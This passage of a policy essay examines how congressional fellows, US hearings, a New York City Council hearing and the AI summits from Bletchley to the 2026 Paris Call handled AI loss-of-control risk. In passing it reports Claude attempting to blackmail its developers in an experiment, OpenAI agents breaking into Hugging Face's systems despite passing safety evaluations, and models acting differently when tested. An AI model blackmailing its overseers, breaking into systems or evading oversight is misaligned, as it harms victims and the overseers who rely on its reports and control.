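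Critics of the network worry less about its size than about where its people work. A company's lobbyist visits an office for half an hour, whereas a fellow works there every day and may draft the questions for a hearing. Only a dozen of the thousands of people working for Congress in 2023 were fellows, but they included one in the office of each senator helping Schumer with AI. Critics also object that much of the money came from one foundation with a settled view of which risks matter most. A staffer who consulted a fellow, a think tank and an outside expert might hear the same conclusion from all three and mistake it for independent confirmation. Concealment, some of it deliberate, adds to the suspicion. The head of CeSIA writes that nearly all the think tanks whose members discuss existential risk freely in private obscure it in public, and that CeSIA once removed the page about risks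 from its own website.

The senators who had funded fellows did not all come to favour strict controls on advanced AI. Blumenthal proposed licences, but Young told Politico in 2024 that the more people learned about the models, the more comfortable they became with the modest steps the government had already taken. Two senators are weak evidence of the fellows' influence, and Blumenthal may have wanted a fellow because he already favoured regulation. But Young's case suggests that a fellow can bring a subject to a senator's attention without deciding what the senator thinks of it.

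The charge of outsized access fits Britain better than the United States. In Britain, a few advisers had to convince one prime minister, who could create a taskforce and call a summit without new legislation. In Washington, people with the same kind of access reached a few of the 535 members of Congress, most of whom were also hearing from the industry.

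## What legislative hearings change, and what they leave as it was

A hearing presents a warning to a whole committee at once, while fellows and lobbyists reach legislators a few at a time. It also reaches anyone who watches the recording or reads about it. Holding one doesn't commit anyone to anything, so a chair can hold a hearing on human extinction without proposing a law. Hearings are therefore an easy first step for an idea near the edge of the Overton window, but poor evidence that a legislature is about to act.

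### How a hearing works

In the US Congress, committee and subcommittee chairs come from the majority party. They decide whether to hold a hearing, set its topic and choose most of the witnesses. The minority can usually invite a witness, but it can't schedule hearings. In April 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, then in the minority, held a panel discussion at the Capitol instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) describes a 75-minute event with two researchers from North American universities and two from Beijing. It looked much like a hearing, but Sanders could not make a company send anyone. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Democrats will retake Congress in 2027, which will give them the power to call hearings.

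What a hearing can produce depends largely on who is called to testify. In May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Brad Smith of Microsoft, and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. The Independent's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress* reports that all four urged lawmakers to streamline policy for AI projects. The Republican chair, Ted Cruz, asked each of them what would happen if the United States adopted heavy-handed regulation in the European style, and by his account they all agreed it would be disastrous. In Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, he calls this some of the day's most consequential testimony because the witnesses came from "different parts of the AI universe". But all four represented companies that such rules might have cost money, so their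 agreement is weak evidence about regulation. It was still useful to Cruz, who was about to introduce a bill to shield AI developers from regulation.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5 AI-related witnesses at congressional hearings in 2017 and 102 in 2025. Industry was the largest group in 2025, with 37 percent of the witnesses, while academics' share had fallen to 15 percent. The report also says that industry's share nearly tripled from 13 percent, but that baseline must come from a year other than 2017, when each of the five witnesses made up 20 percent of the total.

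After the opening statements, members take turns asking questions, often for five minutes each. Many questions aren't requests for information. Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025), in *C-QUERI*, give the example of a member who accuses an official by asking whether it isn't true that the agency failed to act. They collected transcripts of 16,130 hearings from 2003 to 2022 and trained software to predict a questioner's party from the wording of the question alone. The software was right 59 percent of the time, 8 points better than always guessing the more common party. Its accuracy exceeded 70 percent in some committees and was little better than chance in others.

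Rudra and colleagues take this as a sign that partisanship pervades hearings. It is weaker evidence about whether members are performing or learning. Two members from opposite parties who both want a clip for the evening news might use the same words, and the software could not tell them apart. Two members who sincerely want to know different things might sound partisan. The first possibility matters more for AI risk because some people in both parties worry about it.

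Members have good reasons to perform at hearings. Five minutes of questioning is too short to learn much about machine learning, and their staff can call an expert at any time. Performing is also useful, because a member who says on camera that AI might escape human control finds out whether saying so hurts them politically. Colleagues who have kept the same worry to themselves find out too.

Unlike a press release, a hearing also makes a company face questions it did not choose, and a knowingly false answer under oath is perjury. The threat of prosecution works best for facts about the past, such as what a company knew about an accident and when. It does little for forecasts, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a witness who put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent believed it was 20 percent. It also doesn't prevent a truthful "I don't know", which a company can make more likely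 by sending a witness who wasn't involved.

### The Senate's hearings of 2023 and 2024

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, ran six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 as chair of a Judiciary subcommittee. They had 21 witnesses and lasted 15 hours in total, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026). Given these hearings, Sanders was a little unfair when he complained at his panel that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat from AI.

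At the first hearing, in May 2023, the witnesses were Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor and frequent critic of the AI industry. Blumenthal read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. Altman did not tell the senators that his industry could "cause significant harm to the world" until Marcus pointed out that he had never said what he feared most. Two weeks later Altman signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The exchange shows how a hearing can soften a warning even when the chair has just quoted it. Altman also called for licensing of the most powerful models, a position he later abandoned.

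The conversation had changed a good deal by July, when Blumenthal heard from new witnesses Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks. Bengio and Russell talked about losing control of machines more capable than people. Blumenthal dismissed the pause that both men had called for in March ("I don't think it's going to happen") and compared the industry to a gold rush without enough law enforcers. Yet in September he and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a plan to license developers of advanced AI, which Congress did not enact.

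After one more hearing on legislation, with witnesses from Nvidia, Microsoft and a law school, the subcommittee turned to journalism and then to faked election videos. These were real problems that mattered to organised groups, including broadcasters, publishers and election officials. The subcommittee didn't return to AGI until September 2024, when four people who had worked in or close to the industry testified. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that outsiders tend to treat human-level AI as science fiction or marketing, but that many people inside the companies are seriously trying to build it. Some of them, she said, think it could lead to human extinction. William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI, thought AGI might be only three years away. He also said that for long periods hundreds of the company's engineers could have bypassed its controls and stolen its most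 advanced models.

Saunders's claim about theft was probably more valuable as hearing testimony than the forecast. Anyone can publish a forecast, but OpenAI was unlikely to volunteer information about its security, and senators could follow up on the claim with the company. They had little time to do so, because Republicans won the Senate that November and Blumenthal lost the chair in January.

### What the senators took for granted

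Hearings can also spread assumptions that nobody in the room examines. Leach looked for these in the six hearings by sorting the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouping passages from the testimony into themes. She found three that industry witnesses often voiced and senators took up: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies building it are advancing American values, an assumption she calls AI nationalism.

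Leach's best example is how the hearings treated AI's benefits. Altman told the subcommittee that OpenAI hoped to build tools that would one day help with climate change and cancer, but that its current systems couldn't do this. In the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Leach argues that assuming such benefits makes present harms seem worth accepting. Presenting AI as inevitable also makes slowing it down look pointless, and presenting it as patriotic makes critics look disloyal.

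The paper is less convincing about where the senators got these ideas. To show that the idea that AI is inevitable passed from industry to the Senate, Leach pairs a remark by William Dally of Nvidia, that the AI genie is out of the bottle, with the same metaphor from Senator Cory Booker. But Booker spoke in May 2023, four months before Dally, and the metaphor had been a cliché for decades.

Her method makes it hard to judge how dominant the three assumptions were. She set out to find industry-dominated framings, worked alone, and does not report how often anyone voiced or disputed each assumption. She writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her own list has 21 witnesses. It labels eight of them (38 percent) simply "Tech Industry". Including three with mixed labels brings the total to 11, and including Toner and Saunders, who had left the industry and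 came to criticise it, brings it to 13 (62 percent).

Some of the testimony supports a different reading from Leach's. She treats Russell's estimate that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion as an inflated promise. But Russell called that value a "huge magnet" pulling developers forward, so it is also a reason the race is hard to stop. Leach says that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation that might slow AI or limit the companies' power, but both had proposed licences, which could do either. Her premise that the technology will never live up to the claims also looks much weaker now. By December 2026 AP was describing models that solve complex, multistep problems on their own and write their own internal code.

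Later hearings support her third assumption more strongly than the paper does. When Republicans took over the committees in 2025, competition with China became the usual reason for discussing AI.

### Both parties ask about losing control

In June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official. Beall told the members that there were two races, the familiar contest with China for economic and military advantage and a race to superintelligence, which he thought could end badly for everyone.

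Members of both parties took up the second race. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* collects their remarks. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail its developers. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that do AI research themselves. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, said no model, American or Chinese, should be released until it was known to be safe. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues.

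The anti-China framing probably helped Republicans raise loss of control, since doing so at a hearing on how to beat China did not risk making them look soft on China. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether any country's mistake could produce an independent superintelligence that the whole world would have to contain. She had already used her five minutes on other questions, so nobody answered. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted something like the Geneva Conventions for AI and asked Beall what it should cover. Beall began with weapons, and time ran out just as he got to superintelligence.

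Transformer wrote that the members' grasp of the subject would have been unthinkable a few months earlier, but noted that Congress still seemed ready to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate dropped the ban within a week. The hearing contributed little to that decision, because governors and Republican senators were already campaigning against the ban for other reasons.

By April 2026 members no longer needed to cite China to bring up catastrophe. A House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable, which is less formal than a hearing, on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, said he recognised that AI was here to stay, then asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, didn't think AI would kill everyone but wanted the government to fund serious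 safety research. Crane shared the assumption of inevitability that Leach had found in the Senate, but he was still alarmed.

The same meeting covered chatbots that might see sensitive government data, fake pornography, the war with Iran, energy use, and how a congressional district could attract AI firms. AP reports that Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith that Congress would adopt common-sense guardrails. When every member raises a different worry, a meeting can increase general concern without bringing members closer to agreeing on a bill.

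The Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026 was narrower and dealt with an actual incident. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hawley, now a chair, titled the hearing "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". He argued that AI developers should pay for the damage their products cause, as other manufacturers do. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked companies and the government to tell the public more about such incidents. Blumenthal dismissed the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge because companies could simply abandon it.

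The hearing closed without agreement on next steps, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Hawley and Blumenthal had been working on the problem together since May 2023. In that time, their evidence of the danger had changed from an old quotation of Altman's to an actual break-in with a known date and victim, and Hawley now preferred a remedy closer to ordinary law than licences had been. But his party and the White House still mostly preferred voluntary commitments.

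### New York City compels the companies to appear

Five days later the New York City Council, a much less powerful body, got four of the largest developers to testify under oath on one day. The Council has little authority over how companies train AI models. It can issue subpoenas, which are orders to appear, but seldom does. In August City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026) pointed out that Menin, the Council's speaker, talked often about stronger oversight but had issued no subpoenas in eight months. The AI hearing gave her a conspicuous chance to start, and that may have been one of her motives. Another may have been the reason she gave, that the city had to act because Washington was letting the companies regulate themselves, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*.

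Meta agreed to attend. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports Menin as saying that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the Council threatened to subpoena them. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, stayed away even after it received a subpoena. Gioino's *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (2026) reports that two of the three former insiders who testified were also under subpoena. A subpoena can help willing witnesses by letting them tell a former employer that they had no choice.

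The hearing was unusual in scale, though the city's description of it as the first of its kind in the world overlooks the Senate's hearings. All 51 members of the Council were called to sit together for the first time since 2022, and the hearing lasted nearly ten hours. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had made news around the world the month before, said it was more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, made claims that are easier to check, saying that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had reasonable-looking scores on their safety evaluations and that OpenAI took days to find out what they had done.

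Menin asked each company to quantify the risk in the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the figure was 1, 10 or 20 percent because none of these was acceptable. She added that OpenAI should not train a model unless it could make an "extremely strong case" that people could keep it under control. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Menin called this "flippant at best".

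Dwyer's answer was better than Menin acknowledged. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate that probability, and Coxon's and Turner's figures are personal judgments. Dwyer also stated, under oath, a standard that legislators can hold her company to. They could ask questions with factual answers, including whether OpenAI had made such a case for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, who had reviewed it, and what it said.

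Another exchange showed that putting a witness under oath doesn't help when she lacks the information. When Council members asked about researchers whom OpenAI had fired, allegedly for sharing information about rogue agents, Dwyer said that she had not been involved in the decision and did not know whether that was the reason. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Dwyer pointed instead to OpenAI's policies against retaliation. Her answers may all have been true, but the Council had not compelled OpenAI to send a witness who had made the decision.

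SpaceXAI eventually yielded to legal pressure. After city officials said they might ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, the company was due to testify on 16 October, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*. The Council was still considering ten AI bills, including requirements for outside validation and for a human to be able to shut a model down. Alice Friend of Google had supported a "comprehensive" federal framework in her testimony, which could move the whole question to Congress, where no action had been taken.

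### Whether attention spreads beyond the room

Legislators were talking more about AI well before any of these hearings. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021) found more than three times as many mentions of AI in the congressional record in 2019 and 2020 as in the two years before. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 1,889 mentions in legislative proceedings across 75 countries in 2024, up 21 percent from 1,557 in 2023 and more than ninefold since 2016.

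The previous year's edition, as *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) cites it, gives 2,175 mentions for 2023, up from 1,247 in 2022. The two editions differ by more than 600 for 2023. Combining the older edition's 2023 figure with the newer edition's 2024 figure would suggest that attention fell by 13 percent, although it rises within each edition. The totals also count a speech about AI in farming the same as a speech about extinction, so they cannot show whether legislators took any interest in AGI.

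In January 2026 an independent analyst tried to measure that interest for a few hundred dollars. He used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for public statements about AI by every member of Congress. He used a second, GPT-4o, to score the statements on how seriously each member took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how far competition with China drove their views. The search found no substantial statement on AI from 151 of the 535 members. About 20 members, roughly 4 percent, appeared to take AGI seriously.

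The 21 members of Congress on the published list are ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Sanders. The analyst judged seven of them, including six Republicans, to be concerned only or mainly with winning a race against China. The other 14 seemed to take AGI seriously for some other reason as well. CeSIA's higher count of 40 covers members who had merely discussed the subject.

Some of the entries are doubtful. One Republican is listed for calling AI one of the century's most consequential technologies, which many people who have never thought about AGI would say. Another is listed because he once recorded a podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The analyst checked many of the quotations and some of the scores himself, and warned that the scores were noisy, but he did not compare them with a set that people had scored independently. A web search also favours members who talk a lot. A legislator who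 worries in private, or whose remarks appear only in a long video, looks the same as one who has no opinion.

Transformer named seven members who raised questions about safety or control at the June 2025 hearing, and only three of them, Krishnamoorthi, Moran and Tokuda, are on the list. Johnson, who had talked about scared colleagues, is not. Either the models missed what the others said, or the others asked a good question at the hearing and did not return to the subject.

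Tokuda's place on the list, by contrast, is based on very few statements, and the one the analyst quotes is her question at the hearing. Blumenthal and Hawley, who had led the Senate's hearings, are also on the list. So at least five of the 21 came from the two panels that had discussed the subject at length. The hearings may have convinced them, or they may have sought out the hearings because they were already worried, as Blumenthal's choice of witnesses in July 2023 suggests. Finding out which is true would require comparing what members said before and after a hearing with what colleagues on other committees said over the same months.

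## What international summits change, and how their subject drifted

A government invited to an AI summit must decide by a fixed date whether to go, whom to send and what to sign, whereas a legislator who skips a hearing on AI seldom has to explain why. A ministry has to prepare a brief, which may become the country's first official position on the subject. Summits also produce agreed texts that officials can cite later, and they can create organisations that keep working afterwards. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had all of these effects. Later summits in the series kept the format but mostly dropped safety as a subject.

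### Bletchley Park

In March 2023 the British government still planned to have existing regulators oversee AI with a light touch. By June, Rishi Sunak had announced a summit on the safety of the most advanced models. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, attributes much of this shift to the release of ChatGPT, which sharpened doubts about whether light regulation was enough. Sunak was also hearing from advisers and company heads who took the risk of extinction seriously.

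Cheung (2025) puts more weight on the mood of the time, arguing in *Generative AI, generating crisis* that talk of "existential threats" created a sense of crisis in which policymakers came to see AI as a threat to the interests of all humanity. She argues that Britain changed its approach to governing AI in response, and concludes that the ability to set the digital policy agenda is becoming a source of power in its own right.

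Her explanation is hard to separate from the simpler one, because the warnings and the new models arrived within a few months of each other. The European Union faced the same models and headlines, and it added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act it was already negotiating. Britain set up an institute and held a summit but did not regulate the development of advanced models. The government that took office in 2024 had promised to regulate it, but had not done so by the time *From Turing to Tomorrow* came out. A sense of crisis may explain why Britain acted in 2023, but not why it chose research and diplomacy over law.

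Some governments had new AI policies to present at Bletchley. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that President Biden issued a long executive order on AI in the days before the summit. His officials had been working on it for months, so the summit probably influenced its date more than its contents. Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American AI safety institute while in London.

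Harris's position differed somewhat from the host's. She described an old man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, and asked whether that was not "existential for him". A summit can make a government take a position, including the position that the host has chosen the wrong subject.

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the British government. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as a source of substantial risk. The declaration does not mention extinction, AGI or superintelligence.

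The signatures are weak evidence of what the governments believed. According to CSIS, the discussions at Bletchley treated the AI systems of the time as "relatively easily controlled" and as posing no existential risk. But the signatures changed what officials could safely say. A minister in Nairobi or Jakarta who wanted to talk about catastrophic harm from AI could now quote a document their own government had endorsed, instead of having to quote Geoffrey Hinton.

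The governments also agreed to meet again in 2024, which gave everyone another deadline. They backed a shared review of the evidence, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. The report summarises research on what advanced models can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, and leaves policy recommendations to governments. Its first full edition recorded wide disagreement among experts about loss of control, which some considered implausible and others likely. An official could therefore cite the report to show that the question was serious, but not to settle it.

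Critics thought the Bletchley summit had made speculation about AI's future respectable. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the effects of algorithms, objected in *AI Safety Summit* to the focus on hypothetical futures when workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling traumatic text for ChatGPT. Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar, two think-tank analysts who wanted AI to spread faster, thought Britain could have used its influence to promote useful AI instead. ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* quotes them calling the emphasis on existential risk "expedient but misguided".

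The critics were right in 2023 that no known advanced model had got seriously out of control. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, but it was the kind of unintended control problem that the declaration had described. The complaint about the guest list has held up better. Most civil society groups that came for the summit were not invited and met separately at the British Library, so the people who knew most about present harms had little say in what counted as safety.

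### From safety to action to impact

The second summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul in May 2024, produced the series' most precise description of losing control of AI. In the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which reprints the summit's three texts, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union recognise that a model could pose a severe risk by evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out thresholds beyond which a model's risk would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. Sixteen companies, including some from China and the Middle East, promised to set their own thresholds, according to a UK government press release.

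The drift also began in Seoul. The word "catastrophic" had disappeared, and leaders now described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". China was also less interested, or at least less willing to sign. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that Chinese officials attended the ministers' meetings but China did not join the agreement.

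France called the next meeting, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who had hoped it would continue Bletchley's work, describes it in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the EU followed with a €200 billion fund. The opening speaker told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. The organisers put discussion of the new International AI Safety Report in a back room, and participants discussed companies' safety frameworks only at events they had hurriedly arranged in hotels around the city. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* adds that the official programme did not follow up on the promises companies had made in Seoul.

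US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. "I’m here to talk about AI opportunity," he said (Nover 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the speech as a correction to the pessimism of earlier summits.

Neither the United States nor Britain signed the Paris statement. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the *Times* that the Americans had insisted that the text not mention existential risk, environmental harm or the United Nations. Observers mostly attributed the American refusal to the statement's language on diversity and inclusion. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions of national security.

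Critics who say the Paris summit abandoned its purpose have a strong case, since governments had promised in Seoul to work on thresholds and the summit barely addressed them. Discussion of extinction risk gave way mostly to discussion of investment. Defenders usually say that France made room for present harms and for countries that want to use AI, but Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, found discussion of present harms muted as well.

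India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. Its aims were to widen access to AI and deploy it at scale, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* quotes India's technology minister as claiming more than $250 billion in promised infrastructure investment. Companies made two voluntary pledges, one to share data on how people use AI and the other to test models in more languages. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) nevertheless describes both as safety commitments.

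The Bletchley Declaration uses "risk" or "risks" 18 times. The New Delhi declaration, as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade (*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026), doesn't use either word, or "safety". Its closest reference is a clause about the importance of understanding "potential security aspects". The United States, Britain, China and Russia all endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

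Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* lists two priorities: prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe" use of AI. Safety is therefore back on the agenda, but only as one of three adjectives. The Swiss have a budget of about 6 million francs and will save money by not holding a meeting of heads of government, according to Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*. A prime minister who isn't going to the summit has less reason to settle a position before it. Switzerland announced these plans in the summer of 2026, before public alarm about AI rose sharply that September.

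### Trump, Xi and a second Paris text

On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the UN Security Council that advanced AI could escape human control and asked for international safety standards. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and arrangements for emergencies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed any global regulator.

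Xi Jinping arrived at the White House the next day. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), this was the first time he and Donald Trump had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), claimed that China did too. After the talks he contradicted this claim, telling reporters that China wanted to stop American progress and that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". His reason, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports, was that America was at least a year ahead.

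China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 had already asked developers to make sure AI always stays under human control, so Xi seems to have been restating a settled position more than responding to that month's warnings. The position also carried little risk for him, since the country that is behind in a race loses less if everyone slows down. Still, he did not have to raise the subject on a state visit that also covered Taiwan and trade.

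The US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with a session due by November. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought the two countries shared a risk but would keep competing. Rivals can use an incident channel without slowing down or agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. But a government can report only what it knows, and by Daniel Kokotajlo's account even OpenAI was slow to learn what its agents had done at Hugging Face.

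Macron had hosted the summit that dropped the subject of risk, but he returned to that subject on 9 November. About 50 leaders, company heads and researchers joined him by video, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The Dutch foreign ministry published the resulting Paris Call as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its supporters want independent evaluations of advanced models, shared reporting of serious incidents and mechanisms for shutting models down. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the evaluations should cover loss of control, but that the French presidency specified no timetable or penalties. CeSIA, a French think tank, said the text lacked means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris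 Call* (2026).

France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed first. Britain, Japan and the United States took part but were not among those six. Two weeks later, in a video message to a summit in Barbados, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they could sell in a market (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, 2026). Such a rule would provide the enforcement the principles lack, but only if countries with large markets adopted it.

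The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, co-hosted the Barbados meeting and asked governments to start discussing a common framework for managing AI risks. He urged them to establish safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). He supported his appeal partly by citing AI developers' own warnings of existential risk (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). He was due to leave office at the end of December, with most of that year still to run.

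| Text | Gravest harm in the text | Loss of control | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Unintended issues of control" | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | "Severe risks", such as help with biological weapons | Evading human oversight, with examples | 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | Risks to the integrity of information | Absent | About 60 signatories, without the US or UK |
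| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | Absent | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Misuse and serious incidents, including cyberattacks | A subject for evaluations and incident reports | 6 countries at first, 18 leaders two weeks later |

### Why the subject drifted

Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* lists changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition as possible reasons for the shift between Bletchley and Paris. The dates rule out, or at least weaken, some explanations.

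Changes of government, the most popular explanation for the drift, account for only part of it. France had chosen the name "AI Action Summit" before Sunak lost office in July 2024 and Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, since the leaders at Seoul were already looking forward to the summit under that name in May 2024. France also had the same president at the time of Bletchley, the Action Summit and the Paris Call. Trump's return explains the tone of Vance's speech, and probably the American conditions on the text. It explains less about Britain, where the Labour technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that losing control of AGI would be catastrophic and that governments must avoid it "at all costs".

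Britain's later conduct, however, suggests that the US position mattered. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement because the text said too little about security, but it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which says even less. The United States made the same choice each time. Britain may have lowered its standards, but a wish to stay close to its ally would explain both decisions.

Rivalry with China can't explain the drift alone either, since it was already intense when the United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. It had intensified by the Paris summit, which took place weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American investors with a cheap and capable model. On the sidelines of the New Delhi summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply that Fortune describes as an effort to counter China. Rivalry gives governments a reason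 to avoid promises that might slow their own companies. It gives them less reason to avoid an incident channel, which protects both sides, and may even give them a reason to set one up.

Including more governments should weaken a declaration, because each one can object, and many poorer countries worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it. The table fits this fairly well. The two strongest early texts had fewer than 30 supporters each, and New Delhi's had almost 90. The Paris Call also fits, since a few willing governments signed a stronger text and then invited others. But a leaked draft of the 2025 Paris statement, which Transformer's *Leaked* published days before the summit, barely mentioned risk, so the host had largely left the subject out before most governments arrived.

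Some speakers in Paris dismissed the danger, but governments' belief in it seems to have fallen less than the priority they gave it. Kyle's statement and the speed with which leaders took up the subject again in 2026 both suggest this. The officials at Bletchley also had not thought the models of 2023 were an existential threat, and the much more capable models of 2025 gave no obvious reason to worry less.

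The host's interests best fit the timing of the changes in subject. Britain wanted a leading role in AI safety, France wanted investment, and India wanted access and infrastructure, and each held a summit about what it wanted. The host sets the title, the programme and the first draft, so it has much the same power over a summit as a chair has over a hearing. But four summits are too few to settle the question, and governments may apply to host because they already want to change the subject. The explanation also fails for November 2026, when France still wanted investment but AI agents had carried out a break-in and public alarm was loud.

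Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), published that March, had argued that rapid progress on global AI governance might become possible only through a crisis. Events that autumn partly supported this argument, as leaders met within weeks and again wrote about loss of control, but everything they agreed to was voluntary.

### What lasted

The institutes survived the loss of interest, but the first two changed their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute dropped "safety" from its title that June. The British institute kept much of its original work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's researchers testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a skilled person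 about 20 hours. The researchers also study whether models recognise tests and behave differently during them, a question that comes directly from worries about loss of control.

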